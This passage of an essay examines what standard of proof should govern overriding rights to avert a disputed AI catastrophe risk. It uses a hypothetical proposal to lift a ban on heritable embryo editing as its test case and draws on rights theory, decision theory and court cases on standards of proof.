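# How much evidence is needed to override rights when experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe

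## Rights, emergencies and evidence: the terms and a test case

A right protects a person against treatment that others might find useful. A surgeon may not take a healthy patient's kidney without consent, even if someone else would gain more than the patient would lose. Yet many philosophers accept that an emergency can justify acting against a right. Their standard example is a hiker who breaks into a stranger's locked cabin to escape a blizzard.

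Some dangers are harder to see than the hiker's blizzard. Some researchers think that future artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe that would kill a large part of humanity, and some people argue that a danger of that size would justify setting individual rights aside. Informed estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe range from well under one percent to ten percent or more. This leaves unclear how good the evidence of a danger must be before anyone may act against a right in order to avert it, and what a decision-maker should make of disagreement among well-informed people.

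### What a right is, and what it means to override one

The kind of right that matters most here is what legal theorists call a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the standard definition: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes them to her. The duty can also be to refrain from something, as with everyone's duty to each child not to abuse them. If B fails in the duty, B wrongs A in particular, and A can complain of it.

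A privilege is a simpler kind of right. A person has a privilege to do something when they have no duty not to do it. Someone who finds a shell on a beach, for example, has a privilege to pick it up. Many familiar rights combine privileges and claims. A couple's right to decide whether to have children includes a privilege to have them and a claim that others not interfere.

These definitions leave open how strong a right is. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson addressed that question in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977) with the case of a child who will die without a certain drug. The only supply within reach is in a locked box on the back porch of its owner, who is out of town and cannot be contacted in time. Thomson thought it plain that the rescuers may break open the box. In her vocabulary, they *infringe* the owner's rights because they do what he had a right that they not do. They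 would *violate* his rights only if they also acted wrongly, which they do not. A right is overridden when infringing it is permissible because something weightier is at stake, in this case the child's need.

Thomson argues that the owner still has his rights even while the rescuers break the lock, because they must afterwards at least offer to pay for the box and the drug. It is hard to see why they would owe him anything if he had no right that they leave his property alone. But *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* argues against the thesis that whoever infringes a right acquires a duty to compensate, so it is safer to hold only that overriding a right may create such a duty.

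Thomson also notes that rights differ in stringency, so the need that permits breaking the box would not permit killing its owner. She treats consent as relevant too. If the rescuers reach the owner by telephone and he refuses, going ahead seems more suspect than it did when they could not ask him.

Philosophers use these words in different ways. Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, accepts most of Thomson's picture but prefers to speak of permissible violations. Russ Shafer-Landau disagrees more deeply in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, which starts from the hiker and the cabin. If the owner has an exclusive right to the cabin, then others have a duty to stay out, and the hiker may not enter. But surely the hiker may enter, so Shafer-Landau rejects the first step and holds that the owner's right never covered emergencies like this one. On his account every right is absolute but has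 exceptions built into it.

Critics object that nobody could list all the exceptions to a right. They add that if the hiker infringed no right, he seems to have nothing to apologise for. Shafer-Landau replies that we can know most of a right's content without knowing all of it, and that the owner's interests can still give the hiker reason to make amends even where they fall short of a right. Whichever view is right, the hiker needs grounds for thinking either that his danger outweighs the owner's right, as Thomson would put it, or that an exception applies, as Shafer-Landau would. In practice, he would rely on the same evidence in both cases, such as the weather.

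### How far rights hold

Absolutists hold that at least some rights never give way. Alan Gewirth defended an absolute right not to be made the victim of a homicidal project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* quotes Kant's "Better the whole people should perish" as the extreme statement of this view. If a measure would infringe an absolute right, no forecast of an AI catastrophe can justify it, however well founded. Many people cannot accept this when enough lives are at stake, and ask whether it would really be wrong to kill one person to save a billion.

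Threshold deontology is an attempt to keep strong rights without that result. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about more good than harm, and threshold deontologists add that this holds only up to a point. They might say that an official may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* is among the best-known defences of rights as limits on what anyone may do, left open whether they hold in the face of "catastrophic moral horror". Under threshold deontology, evidence matters a great deal because somebody has to judge whether the threatened harm crosses the threshold. Critics ask what could make the threshold a thousand lives rather than nine hundred.

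Others treat a right as one consideration among several, though usually a heavy one. W. D. Ross thought that we have many duties, each counting for or against an act, and that what we ought to do depends on how they balance in each case. Brink similarly calls rights "presumptively decisive", meaning they normally settle the matter but can be overridden when respecting them would have bad enough consequences. He sees no need for a precise threshold, just as no precise number of grains makes a heap.

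Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, can weigh rights too, by counting each infringement as a bad result. Thomson, following Nozick, showed why respecting rights may not simply be a matter of minimizing the total number of infringements. Suppose a villain will kill five people unless you kill Charles. Killing Charles would mean one infringement instead of five, but most people still think you may not do it.

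### Acting on the evidence one has

In Thomson's example, the child is certain to die without the drug. Moral philosophers stipulate facts like this so that they can study one problem at a time, but a legislature considering a risk from AI has to act on probabilities.

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads thinks heads and tails are equally likely. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other will kill the patient, but Jill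 cannot tell which is which. If a perfect cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has an expected value of 90.

Jill should clearly prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. In the fact-relative sense of "ought", she ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure, since someone with all the facts would do that. In the evidence-relative sense, what she ought to do depends on how probable her evidence makes each outcome, and she ought to prescribe A. In the belief-relative sense, it depends on her actual credences, whether or not her evidence supports them.

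What is right relative to a legislature's beliefs can differ greatly from what is right relative to the evidence. Members who have read one frightening book may be nearly certain that AI will destroy humanity, and an emergency measure might then be right relative to their beliefs. But a person whose rights are at stake would want them to settle whether it is right relative to the evidence. The disagreement among experts matters here because it is about what the evidence supports.

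Some arithmetic illustrates the stakes. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, say 800 million people, within five years. The low estimate of its probability is 0.4 percent and the high estimate is 10 percent. These round figures illustrate the spread of opinion and don't describe what any group believes today. Suppose a measure would cut the probability by one hundredth of its present value.

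| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe without the measure | 0.4% | 10% |
| Probability with the measure | 0.396% | 9.9% |
| Expected number of lives saved | 32,000 | 800,000 |

The answers differ by a factor of 25. Even the smaller one is large, but a large expected value doesn't show that the experts' disagreement hardly matters. Both answers depend on the assumed cut of one hundredth, for which the example gives no evidence. The calculation also leaves out the people whose rights the measure would infringe. We could count each infringement as a harm in the calculation or treat rights as a limit on what expected value can justify, but we can't choose between these approaches by arithmetic.

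### The test case: lifting a ban on embryo editing

Heritable embryo editing means changing the DNA of an embryo that will become a child, in a way the child can pass on to its own descendants. Most countries with a policy on it forbid it. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a survey of 96 countries, found that 75 prohibit starting a pregnancy with a modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permits it. In July 2026, Japan's parliament passed a law to prevent the birth of "designer babies", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026).

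People oppose heritable editing for two different reasons, one of which is safety. Three gene- and cell-therapy organisations have called for a ten-year moratorium because they think the technology is still too risky for clinical use (Managed Healthcare Executive, *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*). This objection weakens as the technology improves, and it has been improving. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes new studies in which researchers edited embryos with a technique that changes a single letter of DNA, though scientists warned Hunt that significant obstacles remain.

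The other reason is human rights. Van Beers (2020) explains in *Rewriting the human genome, rewriting human rights law* that a recurring idea behind the legal bans is that heritable editing would conflict with dignity, justice and equality. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty in force since 1999, prohibits interventions that seek to modify the genome of any descendants (Center for Genetics and Society, *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*). In 2023 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe recommended keeping the ban on pregnancies involving heritable editing even if the technology is eventually considered safe and effective. Better laboratory results will not overturn a ban of this kind, because its opponents have to show that something outweighs the rights behind it or that those rights were never at stake.

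Suppose a legislature receives a proposal to lift its rights-based bar on parents editing embryos for higher intelligence. The sponsors argue that a more able generation would be better at making AI safe, or at governing it, and so might reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The proposal is hypothetical, but the interests behind it exist. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting in Berkeley, California, at which about 100 people discussed editing embryos to prevent disease and to make people smarter and stronger. The venue is a home base for the rationalists, a community organised largely around an online forum with a particular interest in AI and its risks. Companies in the field may make a more modest case. For example, Origin Genomics, a New York startup, talks about repairing genes that cause disease, according to Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026).

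The proposal raises a question about overriding rights only if there is a right to override, so assume that editing an embryo for this purpose infringes a right of the future child. One reason to think so comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who argues that a person's body and mind are parts of that person, who should therefore have the primary say over what others do to them. The edited child has had no say, because nobody could have asked. Nobody could ask the owner of the locked box either, but the rescuers can buy the owner a new box, while there is no obvious way to give the child back an unedited genome.

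Some people reject this assumption for serious reasons. On the will theory of rights, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, and an embryo can't control anything. Parents also consent to operations on infants all the time, and few of us think a successful operation infringes the infant's rights. Another objection comes from a puzzle about identity that Derek Parfit made famous. If a woman conceives now, her child will have a hard life that is still worth living; if she waits, she will have a different child with a better life. The first child can hardly complain that waiting would have been better for it. Lifting the bar would change which embryos many parents create and when, so some edited children would owe their existence to the change. The puzzle has less force where the parents would have used the same embryo anyway. If the assumption is false, the child has no right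 for the legislature to override, and defenders of the bar must rely on something else, such as equality.

The ban also limits rights. It stops parents from making a reproductive choice they want to make, and they can fairly ask what justifies that. Keeping the law as it is therefore does not avoid the problem, because there are rights on both sides. If the legislature lifted the ban, parents and clinics would do any editing, so the child's complaint against the legislature would be that it withdrew a protection it owed the child.

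Whether the legislature should accept the proposal depends on four questions, which are easy to run together.

1. How strong a case do the sponsors need? Perhaps it is enough that the benefits probably outweigh the infringement, or perhaps acting against a right takes something closer to the proof that a criminal court demands.
2. What must they make a case for? The legislature could be sure that AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and still have no reason to think that edited children, who would need some twenty years to grow up, would reduce it.
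3. What do the existing estimates show? Forecasters may have different events in mind when they give a probability of "catastrophe", and a percentage does not reveal how much evidence stands behind it.
4. What does the disagreement do? If one well-informed adviser says 0.4 percent and another says 10, the legislature might split the difference, pick the adviser it trusts more, or conclude that neither of them knows.

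## Whether overriding a right requires a high standard of proof

Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof from the standard of proof. The side with the burden loses if it fails to make its case, and the standard sets how strong that case has to be. Suppose a neighbour sues you over a broken fence and a prosecutor also charges you with breaking it. Both have the burden of proof, but the prosecutor has to meet a much higher standard and may lose with the same evidence that wins the neighbour's case.

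The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is balanced or missing. In *Davis v. United States* (1895), a murder case, the trial judge told the jurors to convict if the evidence about the defendant's sanity was equally balanced. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because equally balanced evidence should have led to an acquittal.

### Three standards and the reasons for them

American courts use three standards of proof. In most disputes over money, the plaintiff must prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than false. Allegations of fraud often require "clear and convincing" evidence, and the government needs something similar to deport a person or take away their citizenship. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

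Proof beyond a reasonable doubt became an explicit constitutional requirement in the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge agreed with the boy's lawyer that the proof left reasonable doubt, but said that the state's law for juveniles required only a preponderance of the evidence. The boy could have spent six years in a training school. The Supreme Court reversed the finding, reasoning that an accused person could lose both their liberty and their reputation, and that people need to be confident that courts do not condemn the innocent.

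Justice Harlan, who agreed with the result, gave a more general explanation. A judge or jury can never be certain what happened, so some verdicts will be wrong. If courts lower the standard of proof, they free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones. Harlan concluded that the standard should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. In a suit over money, a wrong verdict for the plaintiff is about as bad as a wrong verdict for the defendant, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. He thought convicting an innocent person was far worse than acquitting a guilty one, which is why criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

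*Addington v. Texas* (1979) is closer to the problem of AI risk, because it depended on experts' predictions of danger. Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a mental hospital. He conceded that he was mentally ill but denied that there was any substantial basis for thinking he was dangerous. Two psychiatrists testified that he probably was. The U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence. It held that a preponderance of the evidence could not justify so great a loss of liberty, but it declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

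The Court had several reasons for not requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Commitment is not a punishment, doctors and relatives monitor the patient and can get a mistake corrected, and a seriously ill person who goes without treatment is not fully free. The Court also noted that psychiatrists can rarely be certain. If the state had to meet that standard when predicting someone's behaviour, it might never succeed, and many people who badly needed care would not get it.

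That last argument is open to dispute, because a court could respond to a difficult prediction by refusing to take away anyone's liberty on the strength of it, rather than by asking for less proof. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the case, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and legislatures. The sponsors of the embryo-editing proposal would prefer the Court's reasoning, since nobody can prove beyond reasonable doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. But they would have more trouble with the Court's point about correcting mistakes, because there is no obvious way to reverse the edit.

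The standard of proof depends on more than the size of the loss. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the indefinite commitment of a person acquitted of a crime by reason of insanity, on only a preponderance of evidence that he was insane. Such a person can lose as much liberty as Addington could. The Court thought the cases differed because the acquitted person's criminal act had already been proved beyond reasonable doubt, which it considered a sign of dangerousness.

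It is also unclear how much the wording of a standard changes what juries do. The Court admitted in *Addington* that it had found no study comparing how juries apply all three standards of proof. It kept the distinctions anyway, partly because a standard reflects how much a society values liberty.

### Deriving the standard from what is at stake

Harlan cited an article by the law professor John Kaplan, *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), which puts the comparison of mistakes into a formula. The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to infringe a right to avert a danger. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *C* be the loss from infringing the right when the danger is not real. Let *B* be the net gain from infringing the right when the danger is real, which is the value of averting the harm minus the loss from the infringement.

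The expected gain from acting is then *pB*, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is worthwhile only if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and so

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Kaplan's version concerns trials. *The Uncertainty of Proof* derives it in the same way, by comparing the expected harm of convicting with the expected harm of acquitting. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* gives the result that a jury should convict if the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the badness of acquitting a guilty person and Di the badness of convicting an innocent one. This is the formula above, with Dg in place of *B* and Di in place of *C*.

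Suppose convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Then *C* is 10 and *B* is 1, and the jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Now suppose averting some danger is worth 1,000 times as much as the right that stands in the way. Then *C*, the harm of infringing the right for nothing, is 1, and *B*, the net gain from averting the danger, is 1,000 − 1 = 999. The required probability is 1/1,000, or 0.1 percent.

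| Decision | *C* | *B* | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money dispute, both mistakes equally bad | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Criminal trial, false conviction ten times as bad | 10 | 1 | about 91% |
| Averting a danger worth 1,000 times the right | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |

Under the formula, the importance of a right does not by itself mean that overriding it requires very strong proof. A weightier right raises the required probability, but a greater harm to be prevented lowers it. Criminal courts can demand near-certainty because the harm from a wrong acquittal is limited to what follows from one guilty person going free. Thomson's locked box suggests that the standard can be lower elsewhere. If the rescuers thought there was a one in ten chance that the child would die without the drug, most of us would still want them to break the lock.

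In the example where the danger was worth 1,000 times the right, the formula gave a threshold of one in 1,000, and other ratios work the same way. The gap between the low estimate of 0.4 percent and the high estimate of 10 percent therefore changes the answer only if averting the catastrophe is worth between 10 and 250 times as much as the right. At higher ratios the threshold is below 0.4 percent and both estimates clear it, while at lower ratios it is above 10 percent and neither does. An event that kills 800 million people would seem to outweigh one child's right by much more than 250 to 1, though the proposal would affect many children. This reasoning also assumes that acting would avert the catastrophe, and nobody could promise that embryo editing would.

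The formula also depends on comparing the two mistakes on one scale, which can be difficult even in ordinary trials. An innocent person loses far more if convicted of murder than of petty theft, which might be a reason to require stronger proof for murder. But the MIT notes raise the question of whether acquitting a guilty person also does more harm in a murder case. If both harms rise in proportion, the threshold is the same for both charges.

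Laurence Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, objected to any use of mathematical methods in trials because he thought their usefulness had been greatly exaggerated and they conflicted with other important values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) replies that numerical thresholds can help us understand what standards of proof do, even if no judge ever gives one to a jury. This seems right, but it won't persuade anyone who refuses to weigh the infringement of a right like any other harm.

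### Whether probability is enough

Under the formula, a standard of proof is the minimum probability that the evidence must give a claim. Philosophers call this view legal probabilism. Its critics have described cases in which the probability is high but a verdict still seems wrong.

In a case from L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 of them have paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who paid. Each spectator is therefore 50.1 percent likely to be a gatecrasher, which is above the civil threshold. Yet it would be odd if the organisers could sue any spectator they liked and win by citing the attendance figures. Charles Nesson describes a criminal case in which 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and there is no evidence about which prisoner took no part. Any prisoner picked at random is 99 percent likely to be guilty, but few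 people would convict him on that basis.

Thomson proposed that the case lacks individualised evidence, meaning evidence with the right kind of causal connection to what this defendant did. If a witness saw the defendant climb the fence, the climbing helped to cause the testimony. The attendance figures, however, would have been the same whichever spectators had paid. Critics reply that individualised evidence is hard to separate from statistical evidence, because every kind of evidence works by putting the defendant in a class with others. For example, we trust an eyewitness partly because of how often witnesses in similar conditions are right.

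Other philosophers think that a verdict requires knowledge. Before a lottery draw you can be almost sure that your ticket will lose, but you don't know it, and a juror in the prisoner case seems to be in the same position. Sarah Moss defends a version of this view in which a probabilistic belief can itself be knowledge. On her account, a civil plaintiff wins if the jurors' credence that the defendant is liable is at least 0.5 and this probabilistic belief is knowledge. The legal scholar Ho Hock Lai, in *Should We Be Convicting People We Don't Believe to Be Guilty?* (2025), doubts that a conviction requires knowledge of guilt and finds it more plausible that it requires justified belief.

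Martin Smith's answer is normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if we would need a special explanation for the claim turning out false. If an honest-seeming witness says she saw the defendant strike the guard and she is wrong, we expect a reason, such as bad light or a grudge. If we convict one of the hundred prisoners at random and he turns out to be the innocent one, we need no special explanation, because one of them had to be innocent.

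It isn't obvious why a court should care about any of this if ignoring it would lead to more accurate verdicts. Hedden and Colyvan (2019), in *Legal Probabilism*, argue that legal standards are best understood in terms of probability. They accept that people are reluctant to convict on statistics alone, but suggest there may be no objection in principle to doing so. Defenders of this position point out that courts accept eyewitness identification, even though convictions based on it may well be wrong more than one time in a hundred. They can also question how much weight to put on contrived examples, since we might react differently to realistic cases.

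Smith adapts a thought experiment from David Enoch, Talia Fisher and Levi Spectre that makes the probabilist's position attractive. One justice system refuses to convict on statistics alone, while another is willing to, and so convicts more of the guilty without convicting a larger share of innocent people. It is hard to see why you would choose the less accurate system for your children to live under.

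In *Against Legal Probabilism*, Smith argues that a high probability of guilt is not always enough to justify a conviction. Suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that exactly one of them paid. The police arrest Joe, one of the 100, who is 99 percent likely to be a thief, and the court convicts him. Security footage then identifies the other 99, and the evidence against each of them is the same as the evidence against Joe. It would be unjust to convict some and not others, so the court must convict them all. But then it knowingly convicts an innocent person. Smith concludes that the court should not have convicted Joe.

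A probabilist can reply that every working justice system convicts some innocent people. Smith answers that accepting a risk of mistakes is morally different from convicting a group that you know contains someone innocent. This seems to me the strongest part of his case, though he acknowledges that it covers only statistical evidence that applies equally to everyone in such a group.

Refusing to act on statistics can also be unjust. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross considers people harmed by drugs or industrial products when nobody can tell which of several companies was responsible. If courts insist on evidence that singles out one company, the victims get nothing, which he argues can be a serious injustice.

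Much of the discomfort in these cases comes from blaming a particular person for something they may not have done. A legislature that lifts the bar on embryo editing blames nobody, and policy-makers routinely rely on statistics about groups. It would be strange to reject a warning about a bridge because it was based on the record of similar bridges. So the demand for individualised evidence probably applies less strongly to a forecast of catastrophe than to a case against a spectator at a rodeo.

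Moss's view carries over more easily. Someone could know that a catastrophe is at least 1 percent likely without knowing that it will happen, and the legislature could reasonably ask whether its advisers know even that much. A made-up estimate of 10 percent would meet the formula's threshold but still be a poor reason to override anyone's right.

Smith's concern with consistency also applies here. If the legislature acts against a right whenever there is a 0.1 percent chance of a sufficiently great harm, it has to treat similar proposals alike. Out of 1,000 such proposals, each with a 0.1 percent chance of addressing a real danger, it should expect about 999 to infringe a right without preventing any harm. Under the formula, the one success makes up for the other 999 cases, but the people whose rights were infringed in those cases may not accept that justification.

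### Whether experts can leave the standard to others

If the philosopher Richard Rudner is right, experts cannot simply supply the probabilities and leave the legislature to decide what probability is enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) points out that no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

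Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Heather Douglas traces the idea to philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s who saw that scientists could not keep values entirely out of justifying their claims. She holds that scientists should consider the social and ethical consequences of error when they decide how much evidence to require.

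One objection is that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report that a hypothesis has a probability of, say, 10 percent and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports this is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 10 percent, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough to accept it.

I doubt that this fully answers the objection. A forecaster who says "10 percent" may only be telling us her degree of belief, and she can do that without accepting that 10 percent is the correct figure. But she still had to decide which arguments to take seriously and when to stop looking for more, and her view of which mistake would be worse could affect those decisions. *(A forecaster who dreads missing a catastrophe might well stop at a different point from one who dreads a false alarm.)*

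This creates a danger of counting the same harm twice. Suppose an adviser thinks overlooking a real threat from AI would be terrible, and so leans towards the higher end of the figures she finds plausible. The legislature then applies a low threshold for the same reason. Each step might seem prudent, but together they give the size of the harm more weight than the formula allows. The same thing can happen in the other direction if an adviser lowers his estimate for fear of needless restrictions and the legislature then raises its threshold out of the same fear. To avoid this, the legislature should ask for estimates that leave out the consequences, and consider them only when it sets the threshold.

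### Who bears the burden in the test case

In a free society, we usually expect the state to justify its restrictions. The ban on embryo editing restricts parents, so those who defend it would have to justify it, even though the embryo-editing proposal asks a legislature to change the law and the burden might seem to fall on those who want the change.

*Winship* repeats a principle from *Speiser v. Randall* (1958) that might help. Where one party has "an interest of transcending value" at stake, as a criminal defendant does, the law reduces the risk of error to that party by placing the burden of proof on the other side. The future child has a strong claim to this protection, since it can't speak at the hearing and will have to live with the result. But others can make the same claim. The parents can say that few choices matter more to them than whether and how to have children. The sponsors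 can say that the lives of hundreds of millions of people are at stake, so the defenders of the ban should have to prove that AI is safe.

The sponsors' version would let anyone shift the burden of proof without evidence, simply by naming a large enough disaster. The formula already requires a lower probability when the harm is larger, but the sponsors should still have to show that the probability is that high.

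A better approach is to divide the burden of proof. Because the ban limits the parents' liberty, its defenders should first have to give a sufficient reason for it. We have assumed that the child has a right against this kind of editing, and if that right outweighs the parents' choice, it is reason enough. The sponsors then have to show that reducing the risk from AI justifies infringing the child's right. Someone who rejects the assumption will say that the burden stays with the ban's defenders unless they can find another reason.

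The parents' liberty also affects the standard of proof. Suppose the loss to the child counts as 1 and the parents' gain in liberty as 0.4. If the danger from AI turns out to be unreal, lifting the ban will have done a net harm of 0.6 instead of 1. With a danger of 1,000 on the same scale, the required probability falls from 0.1 percent to 0.06 percent. If the parents' liberty outweighed the child's right, lifting the ban would be justified even if AI were perfectly safe. The sponsors' argument about AI therefore matters only if the child's right outweighs the parents' liberty, and in that case the sponsors bear the burden of making it. If nobody has any real idea by the end of the hearings whether edited children would make AI safer, the ban should stay.

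## What has to be proved: the harm, the risk or the effect of the measure

The sponsors of embryo editing might have to prove the harm, the risk or the effect of the measure. To prove the harm, they would have to show that a catastrophe will happen unless someone prevents it. To prove the risk, they would have to show that the probability of a catastrophe is at least some stated figure, such as 5 percent. To prove the effect of the measure, they would have to show that editing embryos would reduce that probability by enough to justify infringing the child's right. We need to know which of these claims must be proved before we can apply a standard of proof.

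An adviser who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that none will happen. If the sponsors had to prove that the harm will occur, her estimate would count against them on any ordinary standard, even a preponderance of the evidence. But if her estimate is well founded, it supports the claim that the risk is at least 5 percent.

The size of a risk is easily confused with how sure the legislature must be that the risk is that large. If the claim is that the risk is at least 5 percent, the standard of proof for that claim could be anything from a bare preponderance to near-certainty. Texas, for instance, had to prove that Frank Addington was dangerous, which is a claim about risk, but it did not have to prove that he would hurt someone.

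### "Likely" harm in the English care cases

English judges have had to decide what must be proved in child protection cases, where the state may take a child from its parents because of harm that has not happened yet. Under the Children Act 1989, a court can place a child in the care of a local council only if the child is suffering, or is "likely" to suffer, significant harm, usually because of poor parental care.

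The leading case is *In re H. and Others (Minors)* (1995), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. A 15-year-old girl told the police that her mother's partner had sexually abused her since she was seven or eight. A jury acquitted him of rape. Nottinghamshire County Council still asked a judge to place her three younger sisters, aged 13, 8 and 2, in care. It argued only that the man had abused the eldest girl and might therefore harm the others, not that he had already harmed them. The judge was unimpressed by the man's evidence and thought there was a real possibility that the girl was telling the truth. But he was not sure enough to find that the abuse had happened, so he refused the orders.

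The family's lawyer argued that "likely" meant more likely than not, but all five Law Lords rejected this. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main speech, pointed out that someone going walking on a high moor who asks whether it is likely to rain wants to know if there is a real risk of rain. A child may need protection just as much when the chance of serious harm is below 50 percent. "Likely" therefore meant "a possibility that cannot sensibly be ignored", given the nature and gravity of the harm.

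The lawyer had reasoned that because a court must find it more likely than not that a child *is* suffering harm, it must also find it more likely than not that a child *will* suffer harm. Lord Lloyd replied that this confuses what someone has to prove with the standard of proof. If the claim is that harm is a real possibility, a court can accept the claim without thinking the harm will probably happen.

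The judges then split three to two over what could support such a claim. The majority held that the council had to prove the facts behind its prediction on the balance of probabilities (the English term for a preponderance). The younger girls were in danger only if the man had abused their sister, and the council had not proved that he had. Lord Nicholls noted that the Act let councils investigate and courts make interim orders on reasonable suspicion or belief, but used stronger language for a full care order. He also thought that if an unproven allegation were enough, accused parents would have to disprove it to keep their children.

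Lord Browne-Wilkinson, dissenting, imagined officials responsible for air-raid warnings in 1940 who receive five unconfirmed sightings of possible enemy bombers. They can't say that any one sighting was probably a bomber, but they can properly warn of a raid because the reports came in, whether or not they were true. He accepted that the officials could not conclude that bombers were on their way. That may concede too much, because if each report had an independent 20 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be about 67 percent.

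The majority's rule can also protect a child at lower risk but not one at higher risk. Suppose that in each of two families a man is accused of abusing one child, and another child is in danger only if the allegation is true. In the first family, the allegation is 51 percent likely to be true, and if it is, there is a 30 percent chance that he will abuse the other child, so the risk to that child is about 15 percent. In the second family, the allegation is only 49 percent likely to be true, but if it is, there is a 90 percent chance of further abuse, so the risk is about 44 percent. The court may protect the other child in the first family but not the one in the second, who is in almost three times as much danger.

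Anyone who wanted only to minimise expected harm would therefore reject the rule. Its defenders have to argue instead that it protects parents when nobody has shown that they did anything wrong.

### What the later cases changed

The same court considered very similar facts in *In re B (Children)* (2008), where a judge could not decide whether a 16-year-old girl's allegations against her stepfather were true. The children's guardian asked the court to treat a real possibility of past abuse as enough, and it unanimously refused.

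They also rejected the view, held by some lawyers and judges, that serious allegations needed a higher standard of proof. That view came from a misunderstanding of Lord Nicholls, who had said that serious misconduct is usually less common than minor misconduct, so a court may need stronger evidence before it thinks serious misconduct probable. Lady Hale said that the standard was "the simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less", whatever the seriousness of the allegation or its consequences, as Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reported.

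The seriousness of the harm still affects how likely it has to be. A 2009 judgment, excerpted in vLex's *Re S-B (Children)*, explains that a smaller chance justifies immediate action if the child might be killed than if the child might not be sent to school. A council can therefore show a lower probability of harm when the harm is graver, but it must prove the underlying facts just as firmly. This avoids counting the seriousness of the harm twice, and a legislature could do the same for AI.

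The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013) concerned a child who had certainly been harmed, though it was not certain by whom. The three-week-old baby had died in 2004 with several broken ribs. A judge found that someone had injured her deliberately and that it could have been either parent, but did not decide which. The mother later left the father and married a man with two children. Stockton-on-Tees council sought care orders for those two children and the mother's daughter, relying only on the finding that the mother might have injured the baby.

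The council lost. Lady Hale said that because the court had adopted a flexible test of likelihood, it was all the more important to insist on a factual basis for the prediction. Lord Wilson said that the person's responsibility for the harm had to be established as firmly as the harm itself. The council had established only the harm. It could also have relied on the earlier judge's findings that the mother failed to protect the baby, kept her away from health workers and helped to conceal what had happened, but it chose not to.

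The judges disagreed about whether the possibility that she was the culprit could ever count alongside other facts. Lord Wilson and Lord Sumption thought that, as a matter of logic, it could not, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of In the matter of J (Children)* (2013). Most of the other judges thought it could.

### Judging the risk as a whole

British judges have insisted much less on proof of each fact in national security cases. The main example is the House of Lords' decision in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman (AP)* (2001). Shafiq Ur Rehman was a Pakistani citizen who worked as a minister of religion in Oldham. The Home Secretary decided to deport him, alleging that he recruited and raised money for an organisation that supported terrorism in the Indian subcontinent. A special tribunal asked whether the government had proved each allegation to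 "a high civil balance of probabilities", decided that it had not, and allowed Rehman's appeal.

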